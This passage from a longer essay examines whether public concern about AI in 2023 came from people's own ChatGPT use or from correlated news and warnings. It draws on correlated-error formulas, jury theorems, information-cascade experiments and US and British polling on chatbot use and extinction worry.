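Most people who tried a chatbot in the first half of 2023 used an OpenAI model, through the free ChatGPT, GPT-4 or Bing's chatbot. Many had already read the same articles about these chatbots. Their errors are therefore correlated, and a standard formula gives the resulting loss of information.

Suppose that *n* users each estimate the same quantity, such as the share of office work that AI can do. Each estimate is the truth plus an error, the errors all have variance σ², and the correlation between any two users' errors is ρ. What matters is the correlation between errors, so two users who agree because they are both right do not raise it. The variance of the users' average estimate adds up *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ², all divided by *n*²:

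variance of the average = σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

The average of *m* independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent users whose average would be just as precise:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If users' errors are uncorrelated, a million users count as a million independent ones. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.01, they count as about 100, and if it is 0.1, as about 10. At 0.01, the first thousand users already count as about 91, so the other 999,000 add only about nine. However large the crowd, its effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, because averaging cancels the mistakes people make separately but not the ones they share. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives this limit for panels of AI judges.

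Very little copying is enough to produce a correlation of 0.01 between users' verdicts. In a classical model of dependent voting, each person copies an opinion leader with some probability. Suppose that each user adopts the verdict of the same newspaper one time in ten and otherwise relies on her own session, and that the newspaper is right as often as a user is. Any two users then both copy it one time in a hundred, which makes ρ exactly 0.01. If they copied it nearly one time in three, ρ would be 0.1, and a million users would provide about as much evidence as ten independent ones.

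The formula comes from survey sampling. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on the dependent sources' joint precision tend to be "remarkably low".

The ρ for ChatGPT users in 2023 is unknown. The closest measurements come from people and AI models that labelled the same material. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models judge whether one sentence follows from another, and counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been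 independent.

Kohli also estimated that ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. Solving the formula for ρ gives roughly 0.08 to 0.16, and at those values even a million such annotators would be equivalent to only about six to twelve independent ones. This is a loose guide at best, because the annotators were all judging the same sentences and Kohli estimated the figure by sampling from pooled answers, without tracking individual people.

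The formula also assumes that all users' errors are equally large and that every pair is equally correlated, although two colleagues surely have more in common than two strangers. The second assumption does little harm for a plain average, since only the mean correlation matters. Kohli checked the result with a method that does not need equal correlations and got 2.16 votes, almost the same answer. A more serious limit is that the formula applies to many answers to one question. A programmer's view of ChatGPT's code and a teacher's view of its essays answer different questions, unless both people are using those views to judge how capable AI is in general.

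### Juries that share their evidence

Jury theorems are mathematical results about when groups answer yes-or-no questions correctly. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and approaches certainty, if each member is more likely to be right than wrong and the votes are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that votes can be correlated even when voters never speak to each other, because they share evidence, concepts and circumstances. For example, several chemists might run separate tests on the same liquid to see whether it contains a certain molecule. If the liquid's acidity upsets the test, every result is unreliable, and more chemists won't help. A million people who tried ChatGPT at home were similarly relying on much the same evidence, so their numbers would not correct for any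 way in which that evidence was misleading.

Krishna Ladha modelled dependence through correlations between pairs of voters. He found that majorities make better decisions when votes are more independent, but that they can still do better than any single voter when votes are dependent. So users whose judgments are correlated can still provide some evidence. But Kaniovski (2008) proved that adding people to a jury whose votes are positively correlated can make its decisions worse until the jury passes a certain size.

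There can also be a limit to how much adding voters improves accuracy. In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, Dietrich and List (2002) considered a jury whose members all see the same evidence but may interpret it differently. As the jury grows, the chance that its majority is right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. Suppose there was an 80% chance that chatbots' behavior in early 2023 was not misleading about the danger of AI, and that each user interpreted it correctly 70% of the time. A single user would be right 62% of the time, and a majority of a million users 80% of the time.

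The effective-number formula gives nearly the same result in this example. The correlation between two users' errors is 0.11, so the million users are equivalent to about nine independent ones. A majority of nine independent people, each right 62% of the time, would be right 77% of the time.

Whether the users in this example are independent depends on what we take as given. Once we know what the chatbots did, one user's reading tells us nothing about another's, but if we know only whether AI is dangerous, it tells us something, because it hints at whether the chatbots were misleading. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, distinguish four notions of independence and argue that the right one depends on how people interact and what evidence they share. Another of their theorems, described in the encyclopedia, assumes that the circumstances voters share are helpful more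 often than misleading. Larger groups then do better, but they never become infallible unless the circumstances are never misleading.

Extinction also raises what the encyclopedia calls the problem of incredible truths. People rarely recognise a very specific truth, because the evidence for it usually fits many less specific possibilities too. The encyclopedia's example is a panel of climate experts deciding whether temperatures will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees. Similarly, a chatbot session in 2023 would have looked much the same whether AI was going to end humanity or only change office work. We should therefore expect most people not to worry about extinction after using a chatbot, whether or not the danger is real, so their lack of worry is little evidence either way.

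### Do varied uses make users more independent?

Defenders of the own-use explanation can reply that people did very different things with ChatGPT. Programmers asked it for code, lawyers for case summaries, teachers for lesson plans, and others tested it in Welsh or Tagalog. These uses test different abilities, so a lawyer and a programmer need not misjudge it in the same way. If variety lowered ρ from 0.1 to 0.01, a million users would be worth 100 independent ones instead of ten. Varied uses can also show that one program does passable work in dozens of unrelated fields, which no single user could see. For someone worried about general ability, that may be more striking than any one result.

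The reply is partly right, at least for questions about what AI could do in 2023. But a teacher gains from the programmer's session only if she hears about it. According to the encyclopedia, when people share what their opinions are based on, their opinions become more alike, but each person has more information and usually judges better. So the screenshots people shared in early 2023 probably made users both less independent and better informed.

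Studies of AI judges suggest that varying the requests made to a model may not be enough to produce independent evidence. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 judges, each combining an AI model with a prompt, on labelling products for online shops. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within the same model family and 0.34 across families, and the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Changing the prompt added little compared with changing the model family. This only partly tests whether varied requests help, because the judges all did the same job, while ChatGPT's users gave it different ones. Kohli found a much smaller gap between same-family and cross-family correlations, and the three most correlated pairs in that panel each combined models from different companies. On that evidence, users who also tried a rival chatbot may not have added much independent evidence either.

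Variety in the tasks people used ChatGPT for also helps less as the question moves further from the models they used. Lawyers and programmers in 2023 all judged future systems from the same early ones. If those early models were a poor guide to later ones, they misled everybody, whatever the task.

People's expectations also shape what they notice, which is a harder objection. Someone who has read about the Bing chatbot that tried to break up a marriage may ask ChatGPT about its secret wishes and get an eerie answer. Another person who has read that chatbots are glorified autocomplete may ask it to multiply two large numbers, get the wrong answer and feel vindicated. Both have first-hand evidence, but news coverage influenced which test they ran and how they interpreted the result. Jurors in Dietrich and List's model interpret their shared evidence separately, but people who had all read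 the same headlines would lose some of that independence too.

Expectations need not bias all users in the same direction. If half expect ChatGPT to be wonderful and half expect it to be dangerous, some of their errors cancel out in the average. But coverage focused increasingly on warnings in the spring of 2023, so users who began in May probably had more similar expectations than those who began in December 2022.

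On this reasoning, the most independent private signals came from people who tried ChatGPT in its first weeks, before the Bing story and the open letters. But those people had used only a model weaker than GPT-4, and hardly anyone can have tried GPT-4 without having heard some of the alarm.

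## Laboratory experiments on trusting one's own information or other people's

In a cascade, people act against what they found out for themselves, as Carol did when she signed the petition after a reassuring session. For almost thirty years, economists have tested whether people do this by giving each participant a private clue, letting participants see one another's choices, and paying them for being right. If participants rarely went against their own evidence, a cascade among ChatGPT users in 2023 would be hard to believe in even before looking at polls.

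### Guessing the urn

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, drew coloured balls from one of two urns without telling participants which urn it was. Each participant saw one ball in private, and it pointed to the right urn two-thirds of the time. Six people guessed the urn in turn, each hearing the earlier guesses. When the first guesses agreed, the rest usually followed, as the theory predicts. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, reanalysed these data and found that people whose own ball contradicted the cascade guessed against it slightly more than a quarter of the time and otherwise followed it, as Carol did.

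Because six people are too few to show whether a cascade lasts, Goeree and colleagues ran 322 sequences of 20 or 40 students at two Californian universities. Only 25 of the sequences contained a cascade that lasted to the end, although theory predicted one in nearly every sequence. When the balls were right five times in nine, a sequence of 40 students went through seven or eight separate cascades, each about two people long on average.

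In 84% of cases, people who broke a cascade had drawn a ball that pointed against it, so those behind them could learn from the break. When a wrong cascade broke, the next one was right more than 21% of the time, whereas a correct cascade gave way to a wrong one less than 6% of the time. Guesses therefore became more accurate along the queue, which would not happen if people had stopped using their private information.

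Lasting cascades became more common as the private clues improved:

| How often a ball was right | Sequences | Sequences with an unbroken cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in 9 (56%) | 172 | 3% |
| 6 in 9 (67%) | 150 | 13% |
| 3 in 4 (75%) | 30 | 93% |

People with better clues may have trusted them less because better clues also make the earlier guesses more convincing, and wrongly going against those guesses then costs more on average. The figure in the 75% row comes from one experimental session, so it is imprecise. A chatbot session is a very weak clue about the risk of extinction, so the top row is the nearest comparison. In that row, cascades kept collapsing but usually formed again around the same answer.

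People may all make the same guess because their clues agree, so a run of identical guesses doesn't prove that anyone ignored a clue. In *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, Çelen and Kariv (2004) therefore elicited participants' beliefs as well as their choices, by asking how strong a contrary clue would have to be to change their choice. Clues could take any value on a scale, so some were much stronger than others. Someone who would change her mind for a strong enough clue is following the crowd but is not in a cascade. A pollster in 2023 could have asked worried people a similar question, such as what a chatbot would have to do to make them less worried.

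### How much it takes to follow others

Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 cascade experiments and calculated, for each situation, whether participants would have earned more by following others or by following their own clue. Participants should have followed others whenever their own clue was more likely wrong than right, but on average they did so only when the odds that it was wrong were more than 2 to 1. The 2008 working paper of the same title (Weizsacker, 2008) calculated that in situations where following others was best, participants earned only 53% of what they could have, little more than by guessing at random.

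Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, thought these figures exaggerated the bias. Weizsäcker had estimated the accuracy of the clues from the balls that were drawn, although the experimenters had set and announced it. In four treatments, this method implied that the first person in the queue, who had nobody to follow, should bet against her own ball. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues used the announced accuracy instead, on a similar set of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. They still found a bias, but the average person went against her own clue once it had a 61% chance of being wrong, or odds of about 1.6 to 1. When following others was the better choice, participants did so 60% of the time, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's calculation, and they earned 87% of what they could have.

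The correction matters for how much money people lose, but not for Carol's decision. There was a 57% chance that her reassuring session was wrong, or odds of 1.31 to 1, which is below both thresholds. The average participant in her place would have refused to sign. Dan and the others would have known that her refusal reflected her own session, so they could again have learned from someone else's choice.

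Goeree and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by estimating how much weight people give their own ball. In the model they preferred for its simplicity, people treated their ball as if it were about 2.5 balls. In a more complicated model that fitted the data better, the figure was about 1.8. If Carol weighed her session the same way, its odds would rise from 2.33 to 1 to about 8 to 1 under the first model and 4.6 to 1 under the second. Either would outweigh two signatures.

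### The same clue, found by someone else

Ignoring other people's choices can be sensible if you doubt their competence. To remove that reason, Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *Not Learning from Others*, let participants learn what other people had drawn from an urn, not just their guesses of how many of its 20 balls were red. In one condition, a participant made two sets of draws herself. In others, she made one set and a partner made the second, so the total evidence was the same.

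The first experiment had 500 participants in Chennai, India, and partners could talk face to face before guessing. They split the payment for one randomly chosen guess, so neither gained by keeping quiet. The conversations lasted 48 seconds on average, and partners shared some information in 83% of them, yet participants' final guesses responded 54% less to their partner's draws than to their own. When the experimenter told participants what their partners had drawn, their guesses responded about 86% less to those draws than to their own. In one round of a second experiment, with 292 people, partners sat side by side and watched each other draw, but they still gave their partner's balls 41% less weight than their own.

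A third experiment, run online with 4,489 people in the United States and Britain, is a better guide to the populations that pollsters surveyed in 2023. These participants were more educated than those in Chennai. They gave a partner's draws 17% less weight than their own, and doubling the bonus for accuracy made no difference. In a survey afterwards, 77% said they had treated the two sets alike, but this group still gave the partner's draws 15% less weight.

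When participants only watched balls appear on the screen, some labelled as theirs and some as their partner's, the discount fell to 4%, too small to distinguish from zero in the simpler analysis. Clicking a button to draw each ball seems to have been enough to make the evidence feel more important. Typing one's own questions into ChatGPT is much more involving than clicking a button, so a person who did that in 2023 would probably have given the answers more weight than the same answers in somebody else's screenshot.

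In the office example, Carol refuses to sign if she discounts the two signatures by more than about 24% from the weight they deserve relative to her own session. At a 17% discount she still signs, but only just. Using a fuller model that accounts for how many balls each person drew, Conlon and colleagues estimate the online discount at 31%, which would make her refuse. A modest bias can therefore stop a cascade that starts from two people.

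The size of the discount may also depend on whose information it is. *Learning in the Household* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment by the same team with married couples in India. Wives responded equally to their own and their husbands' draws, while husbands responded only half as much to their wives' draws as to their own. When couples decided jointly, they weighed both spouses' draws equally.

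### Finding out or watching

These experiments all gave participants a private clue, but in real life people choose whether to get one. In 2023, many people could have tried ChatGPT for free but only read about it. When participants in experiments must choose between getting a private clue and seeing what others chose, some consistently pick the clue, some consistently pick seeing others' choices, and a substantial minority make roughly the choices that are optimal under the theory.

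Following other people can be better than relying on one's own experience. If three people each relied on their own session with ChatGPT, and each session was right 70% of the time, their majority would be right 78% of the time. A newcomer who had to choose between trying one session and following that majority should follow the majority. But if the three had only watched other people, she might be copying the result of a single session. The value of reading about ChatGPT in 2023 therefore depended on how many of the people quoted had used it themselves.

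### Counting one opinion many times

The economists Eyster and Rabin developed a theory of people who overlook this problem. In their theory, a naive person assumes that everyone she watches acts only on private information, so she counts the same evidence again each time it reaches her through someone else.

Suppose the office staff state how worried they are, on a scale fine enough to reveal all they believe. Count an alarming session as +1 and a reassuring one as −1, which works because the sessions are equally accurate. A rational person only has to add her own session to the last number she heard. A naive person adds her own session to all the numbers she has heard. If Ann's and Bob's sessions are alarming and everyone else's are reassuring, this happens:

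| Person | Own session | Sum of all sessions so far | What a naive person states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Bob | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| Carol | −1 | +1 | +2 |
| Dan | −1 | 0 | +4 |
| Fifth | −1 | −1 | +8 |
| Tenth | −1 | −6 | +256 |

The tenth person is as sure of danger as if she had learned of 256 alarming sessions, even though eight of the ten actual sessions were reassuring. Carol was only 57% sure in the original example, but naive followers become nearly certain, so a little reassuring news would not change their minds.

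A careful reader may even need to subtract some opinions. If two columnists each combined a Geoffrey Hinton interview with some research of their own, a reader who has seen the interview and both columns would count Hinton twice by adding the columnists' views, so she should subtract his view once. Eyster and Rabin tested this idea with Weizsäcker by asking participants to estimate the sum of everyone's private numbers. When people moved one at a time, about three-quarters correctly added their own number to the last estimate. When four people moved at once, some estimates had to be subtracted, and most participants failed to do so. The later estimates became far too extreme, and participants would have earned more by ignoring everyone else.

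Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri, in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, looked for the same mistake outside a university. They placed 665 people from 19 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka in small networks, where each person repeatedly guessed a hidden fact after seeing the neighbours' latest guesses. A rational person would work out which guesses only repeated earlier ones. The villagers' behaviour better fitted a simpler rule of going along with the majority of one's neighbours, without discounting repeated guesses.

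March, Krügel and Ziegelmeyer (2012), in *Do We Follow Private Information when We Should?*, found that people sometimes trust themselves too much and sometimes follow others too much. In their experiment, which had almost 20,000 decisions, some participants watched a queue of people, or of computers programmed to guess, and then made guesses that nobody else would see. They sometimes relied on their own clue when they should have followed the queue, but they lost much more money by following the queue when their own clue was better. The same person can make both errors, giving her own clue too much weight when two others disagree with her, and giving ten matching guesses too much weight when eight of the ten people were copying.

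In 2023 readers met a few warnings many times. Someone could hear of the May statement from a newspaper, a radio bulletin and a cousin on the same day, and a naive reader would count three warnings instead of one. This tendency to count repeats as new warnings is the laboratory finding that most strongly supports the alarm explanation, and it doesn't require anyone to disregard their own information.

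### Rare disasters and pleasant sessions

People also treat rare events differently depending on whether they learn about them from experience or from a description. In 2004 the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues compared people who read the odds of a gamble with people who had to learn them by trying it repeatedly. Those who read the odds chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they really were, while those who learned by trying the gamble underweighted them. Psychologists call this the description-experience gap.

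Small samples partly explain why people underweight rare events. Suppose that pressing a button loses money one time in ten, and someone presses it 15 times. She will see 1.5 losses on average, but she has a 55% chance of seeing one or none. Hertwig and colleagues considered a second cause, that people give too much weight to their most recent results, which usually don't include the rare event.

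People who use ChatGPT learn about it by trying it. A chatbot that did serious harm once in 10,000 sessions, as in the earlier example, would still seem harmless to almost everyone who used it a hundred times. But a million such users would encounter about 10,000 incidents, and a newspaper reader might learn of several in a week. Users would then tend to worry too little about rare harms, and readers too much. A poll that found users less worried than non-users could reflect this gap, and would not show that users knew better.

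Extinction is an extreme case, because no number of ChatGPT sessions could include it. Hertwig's participants who read descriptions also saw exact probabilities, whereas the May statement gave none, so the overweighting of described events may apply only loosely to people who read the statement.

### From urns to chatbots

Participants in these experiments know how accurate the clues are, whereas nobody in 2023 knew how accurate a chatbot session was. Carol does not need the 70% figure, however, because two signatures outweigh one contrary session as long as everyone's session is equally accurate and better than chance. She does need to believe that Ann's and Bob's sessions were as accurate as hers. A programmer who had used GPT-4 for a month might reasonably doubt that about a neighbour who had tried the free version once, and trust his own experience for reasons other than bias.

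In most of these experiments people also see others' choices without the reasons for them, and explanations might have made others' evidence more persuasive in 2023. The conversations in Chennai suggest that people still discount others' information after talking to them, though two strangers discussing coloured balls for 48 seconds have less to explain than a translator describing what happened to her contract. Goeree and colleagues also revealed the correct urn after every round, so their participants could learn how far to trust the crowd, whereas people guessing whether AI will cause extinction have had no such feedback.

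The biggest difference is that everyone in an urn experiment has a clue of their own, while many people in 2023 had never used a chatbot. The laboratory results make it doubtful that many users set aside reassuring sessions because others were worried, as a strict cascade would require. They are much weaker evidence against herding among people like the bus driver, who had no session to overrate and could easily have counted the same warning several times.

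The people warning the public about AI also differed from strangers who had each drawn one ball. By May 2023 they included Sam Altman, the head of the company that made ChatGPT, and Conlon and colleagues cite research in which people responded more to information from celebrities. A user might discount a colleague's ChatGPT session by 17% and still defer to Altman, reasonably assuming that he had seen far more than she had.

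## How many people used ChatGPT, and when concern and searches rose

Most Americans had not used ChatGPT by mid-2023, so they had no experience of their own with it to trust or set aside. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans haven't used ChatGPT* found that only 18% of US adults had ever used it by the third week of July, nearly eight months after its release. Even among those who had heard of ChatGPT, only 24% had tried it. Pew, an American polling organisation that takes no policy positions, surveyed 5,057 people.

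The figure usually given for March is 14% of adults, but it isn't quite comparable with July's, because Pew didn't ask whether people had ever used ChatGPT until July. Pew Research Center (2023) did publish answers from both months to identical questions about particular uses. Among people who had heard of ChatGPT, the share who had used it for entertainment hardly changed (19% in March, 20% in July). The share who had used it to learn something rose from 14% to 19%, and among those with jobs, the share who had used it for work rose from 12% to 16%. So slightly more people were doing what the translator did, which tests a chatbot better than playing with it does.

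Among people who had heard of ChatGPT, about four in ten under-30s had tried it, compared with 5% of those aged 65 and over.

Use has more than doubled since. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 23% in early 2024, 34% in early 2025 and 44% in February 2026. In 2026 Pew changed the question from whether people had ever used ChatGPT to whether they ever use it. Someone who tried it once in 2023 and gave up would have said yes to the old question but probably no to the new one, so the true rise may be a little larger. The surveys also contain some noise. The share who had heard nothing about ChatGPT rose from 27% in July 2023 to 34% in early 2024, though few people are likely to have forgotten about it.

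### The 100 million users

The best-known estimate of early use is much larger. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly active users in January 2023, two months after its launch, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023). UBS relied on data from Similarweb, which estimates website traffic, and put the daily average at about 13 million unique visitors. Wodecki's *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (2023) gave the monthly figure as 123 million.

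Willison (2023) doubted the estimate of 100 million users because Similarweb gets some of its data from browser extensions. He thought a press report citing two people with knowledge of the figures was much more reliable. It gave more than 30 million users and roughly five million visits a day. The two sets of figures can't both be right, since 13 million people a day can't make only five million visits. Visitors also aren't necessarily users in any useful sense. Engadget's *ChatGPT reportedly reached 100 million users in January* quotes one of the UBS analysts as acknowledging that there might be "an element of people just coming to look".

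OpenAI's own records cover a longer period. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, drew on a sample of 1.5 million conversations. It found that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025, and OpenAI gave the number of weekly users as 700 million. At the same ratio, 100 million users in January 2023 would have been about 1.4% of the world's adults, and 30 million about 0.4%. Surveys are a better guide to American opinion than either share. The study also found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, so the typical conversation was not an attempt to get the chatbot to express hidden desires.

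Fortune (2023) reported that the number of unique visitors to ChatGPT dropped 5.7% from May to June 2023. The number of people who had ever used it could only go up, but fewer people were visiting in the weeks before Pew next measured concern.

### General concern rose by 14 points

The question that Pew Research Center has repeated most often asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited (Pew Research Center, 2026). In 2021, 37% were more concerned than excited. The figure was 38% in a survey of 11,004 adults on 12–18 December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release (Pew Research Center, 2023). In the next survey, from 31 July to 6 August 2023, it was 52% (Pew Research Center, *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*).

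This was a large change, though perhaps milder than it sounds. The share who were mainly excited fell from 15% to 10%, and the share who felt both equally fell from 46% to 36%. Unless many people moved in opposite directions, most of the newly concerned had previously felt both equally. Someone with mixed feelings in December needed only a small change in opinion to answer differently in August.

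Between December and August, concern rose 16 points, to 47%, among people who had heard a lot about AI, and 19 points, to 58%, among those who had heard a little. The totals imply that concern among those who had heard nothing was about 46% in December and 40% in August. Rounding could shift the August figure by ten points or more, so these estimates are rough, but they suggest that the rise may have been confined to people who had heard something about AI. Pew's question doesn't show whether they had heard about ChatGPT's abilities or about experts' fears.

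Differences in concern by age fit poorly with the idea that concern came mainly from using ChatGPT. In August, 61% of people aged 65 and over were mostly concerned about AI, compared with 42% of those under 30. At most about 5% of the older group had ever used ChatGPT, so nearly all of its concerned members were non-users. However, these are levels of concern, not changes, and older people may have been more worried about AI long before 2023.

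### Extinction concern did not follow the warnings

If the alarm explanation is right, concern about extinction should have jumped after the warnings of spring 2023. The relevant polls are patchy, but they mostly don't show such a jump.

Monmouth University (2023) interviewed 805 Americans by telephone on 26–30 January 2023, before the Bing story, GPT-4 or any of those warnings. Fifty-five percent were already very or somewhat worried that machines with AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, up from 44% when Monmouth asked the same question in April 2015. The 2023 poll had a margin of error of 5.7 points, so the increase is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 11 points.

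Monmouth's two polls were eight years apart, and ChatGPT had been available for only the last two months of that period. Concern was also no higher among people who had followed AI news closely than among those who had heard little or nothing. Other attitudes had barely changed. In the later poll, 41% thought AI would do more harm than good, compared with 42% in 2015 and 39% in another company's 1987 poll. A majority of Americans already said they were worried about extinction before the prominent warnings of 2023. Similarly, 50% of Americans agreed in a 2017 poll that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, updated until January 2024).

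On 3 April 2023, twelve days after the date on the pause letter, YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. It found 19% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. When YouGov asked 1,989 adults the same question on 20 November, the total was 43%, a fall too small to mean much with a sample of that size. Hinton's departure and the May statement both came between these polls, and concern did not rise.

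The April figure may also have been somewhat high. YouGov explained that the extinction question came third in that poll, and AI Impacts notes that respondents had read a message in favour of a pause before answering a question about one. Since the poll came after the letter, it can't show whether the letter raised concern. The difference between Monmouth's 55% in January and YouGov's 46% in April isn't evidence of a decline, because Monmouth asked about a possible threat and YouGov asked about AI actually ending the human race.

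The increase is clearer in Britain. When YouGov asked Britons to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, 5% chose robots or AI in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023. AI was the only cause to gain in the last fifteen months of that period. But those months included ChatGPT, the Bing story, GPT-4 and the first warnings, so the poll can't separate their effects. The share who expected human extinction in their lifetime was no higher than the year before, at 9% to 11%.

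Support for government contingency plans against robots and AI also rose, reaching 64%. That was 20 points higher than a year earlier and 37 points higher than in 2016, so support had already risen 17 points before ChatGPT existed.

AI Impacts also lists two questions that pollsters asked Americans more than once in 2023. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked how much people worried in daily life about negative effects of AI. The share who worried at least a fair amount was 29% in mid-April and 32% in early June, after the May statement. YouGov found that 36% thought AI-written text was bad for society in January and 34% in May, while the share who thought it was good rose from 13% to 19%. These changes are small compared with Pew's 14 points. Perhaps much of the general rise had already happened by April, or perhaps Pew's three-way choice picks up changes that the other questions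 miss. None of these polls was repeated often enough to tell which.

### Could users account for the rise?

A simple calculation limits how much of Pew's 14-point rise can have come from people's own use. By July 2023, 18% of adults had used ChatGPT. Suppose that 38% of them were already more concerned than excited in December, like the rest of the population. The other 62% could then have changed their minds:

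18% × 0.62 = 11.2 percentage points

Even if ChatGPT alone had made every one of these users mostly concerned, the national figure would have risen by about 11 points, not 14. By the same figures, at least 34% of adults were mostly concerned but had never used ChatGPT, which is about two-thirds of all mostly concerned adults.

The 11-point ceiling is uncertain, partly because users may have been less concerned than average in December. If 31% of them were mostly concerned, as among people who had heard a lot about AI, the ceiling would be 12.4 points. It would reach 14 points if no more than 22% of users had been concerned beforehand. Sampling error also makes the comparison less certain, since the share of users and the size of the rise could each be off by a point or two.

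The ceiling also depends on what counts as use. In its *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023), Morning Consult asked 2,203 American adults on 3–6 April how often in the past month they had used any AI application "like ChatGPT or Bard" (Google's chatbot). A third had done so at least once. With that figure the ceiling is 33% × 0.62, or 20.5 points, which is well above the whole rise.

The table gives the ceiling for three measures of ChatGPT use. The last column shows the share of previously unconcerned users who would have had to become mostly concerned for use to explain the entire 14-point rise in concern.

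| Measure of use | Share of adults | Ceiling on the rise | Unconcerned users who would have had to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever used ChatGPT, July 2023 (Pew Research Center) | 18% | 11.2 points | 125%, which is impossible |
| Used an AI application at least weekly, April 2023 (Morning Consult) | 16% | 10.0 points | 140%, which is impossible |
| Used an AI application at all in the past month, April 2023 (Morning Consult) | 33% | 20.5 points | 68% |

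The third row includes many people who had barely used a chatbot. More than half of Morning Consult's users had used an AI application less than once a week, and 6% of all adults had used one exactly once. These people belong in the calculation if a single striking session can change someone's mind. If it takes regular use, the second row is the better guide, and the share of users again limits how much of the rise in concern first-hand use could explain.

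The 33% figure may be too high for this purpose. Some respondents probably counted photo filters or voice assistants, which they had been using for years. Monmouth found in January that nearly half of Americans used voice recognition every week. Such habits can't explain a change in opinion in 2023 unless they also changed that year. Pew's broader question suggests they didn't change much. Gottfried and colleagues report that 56% of adults in December 2022 and 49% in February 2024 thought they interacted with AI at least several times a week. Morning Consult also interviewed people online, which would tend to miss those without internet, who seldom use chatbots. Pew supplied tablets to panel members who had no internet at home.

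But Pew's 18% is too low for all chatbot use, because it leaves out people who had tried only Bing's chatbot or Bard. The true share was probably between the two, and the ceiling would reach 14 points if about 23% of adults had used a chatbot. These numbers alone therefore don't rule out the possibility that use caused the whole rise.

It is still very unlikely, because even at 33%, two in three unconcerned users would have had to change their minds. Concern among people who had heard a lot about AI rose by 16 points. If concern among ChatGPT users rose by the same amount, entirely because of their own sessions, they would have added about three points (18% × 16) to the national figure, or roughly a fifth of the rise.

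The calculation covers only the effect of use on the users themselves. The translator may have shown her draft contract to a husband who had never opened ChatGPT, and he may have begun to worry about his own job. Pew would count him as a concerned non-user, though his concern came from what the tool did and not from a headline. The 18% ceiling does not apply to this kind of second-hand observation, because one user can show a chatbot's answers to many people. Monmouth found that 60% of Americans had heard of products like ChatGPT by January, though hearing of a product tells a person much less than seeing what it can do.

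### Use doubled after 2023 and concern stayed level

If trying ChatGPT makes people concerned, concern should have kept rising as more people tried it. Pew Research Center has asked its question about concern every year, and the answers can be compared with Gottfried and colleagues' figures for use and awareness. The surveys in each row come from different months.

| Year | Had used ChatGPT | Had heard a lot about AI | More concerned than excited |
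|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | – | 37% |
| 2022 | – | 26% | 38% |
| 2023 | 18% | 33% | 52% |
| 2024 | 23% | 40% | 51% |
| 2025 | 34% | 47% | 50% |
| 2026 | 44% | 48% | 52% |

ChatGPT use rose by 26 points between 2023 and 2026, while concern was the same at the end as at the start. If new users had been as concerned as everyone else in 2023, and use had changed the minds of 68% of those who weren't already concerned (the rate needed in the third row of the earlier table), concern would have risen by 26% × 0.48 × 0.68, or more than eight points, to about 60%.

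Defenders of the own-use explanation can reasonably reply that people who first opened ChatGPT in 2025 had been hearing about it for two years and had probably seen its output many times, so few things about it surprised them. People who tried it in early 2023 had seen nothing like it. Use might also have reassured some people while news about AI worried others, leaving overall concern unchanged.

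The steady level of concern after 2023 is also hard to reconcile with the alarm explanation. The share of people who had heard a lot about AI rose by 15 points, and they presumably heard plenty of warnings. A strict cascade doesn't fit well either, because cascades break easily and three years of daily news about AI offered many chances to break one. Perhaps none of the news was reassuring enough. But such a steady belief looks more like one based on something people find convincing, rightly or not.

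Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* shows that concern among adults under 30 was still rising up to June 2026, while their excitement fell. Since the national figure hardly moved, concern must have eased a little among older adults. Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30 were also more likely than older adults to expect AI to harm both society and themselves, even though younger adults use chatbots most.

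In the later polls, the best support for the own-use explanation comes from young people. They were the least concerned age group in the summer of 2023, and since then they have used the tools most and grown more worried. However, they are also looking for the entry-level jobs that employers might replace with AI, and Pew found that worry about job losses was rising generally. Graduates who can't find work may blame AI even if they have never used it.

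### Searches and headlines

Google Trends, a free tool that publishes search figures, could in principle date the rise in concern much more precisely than annual polls. No published study seems to have compared searches or Wikipedia page views for ChatGPT in 2023 with those for the dangers of AI, so the dates when each kind of interest peaked have not been established. Any study that uses Google Trends to find them will have to allow for how the tool works.

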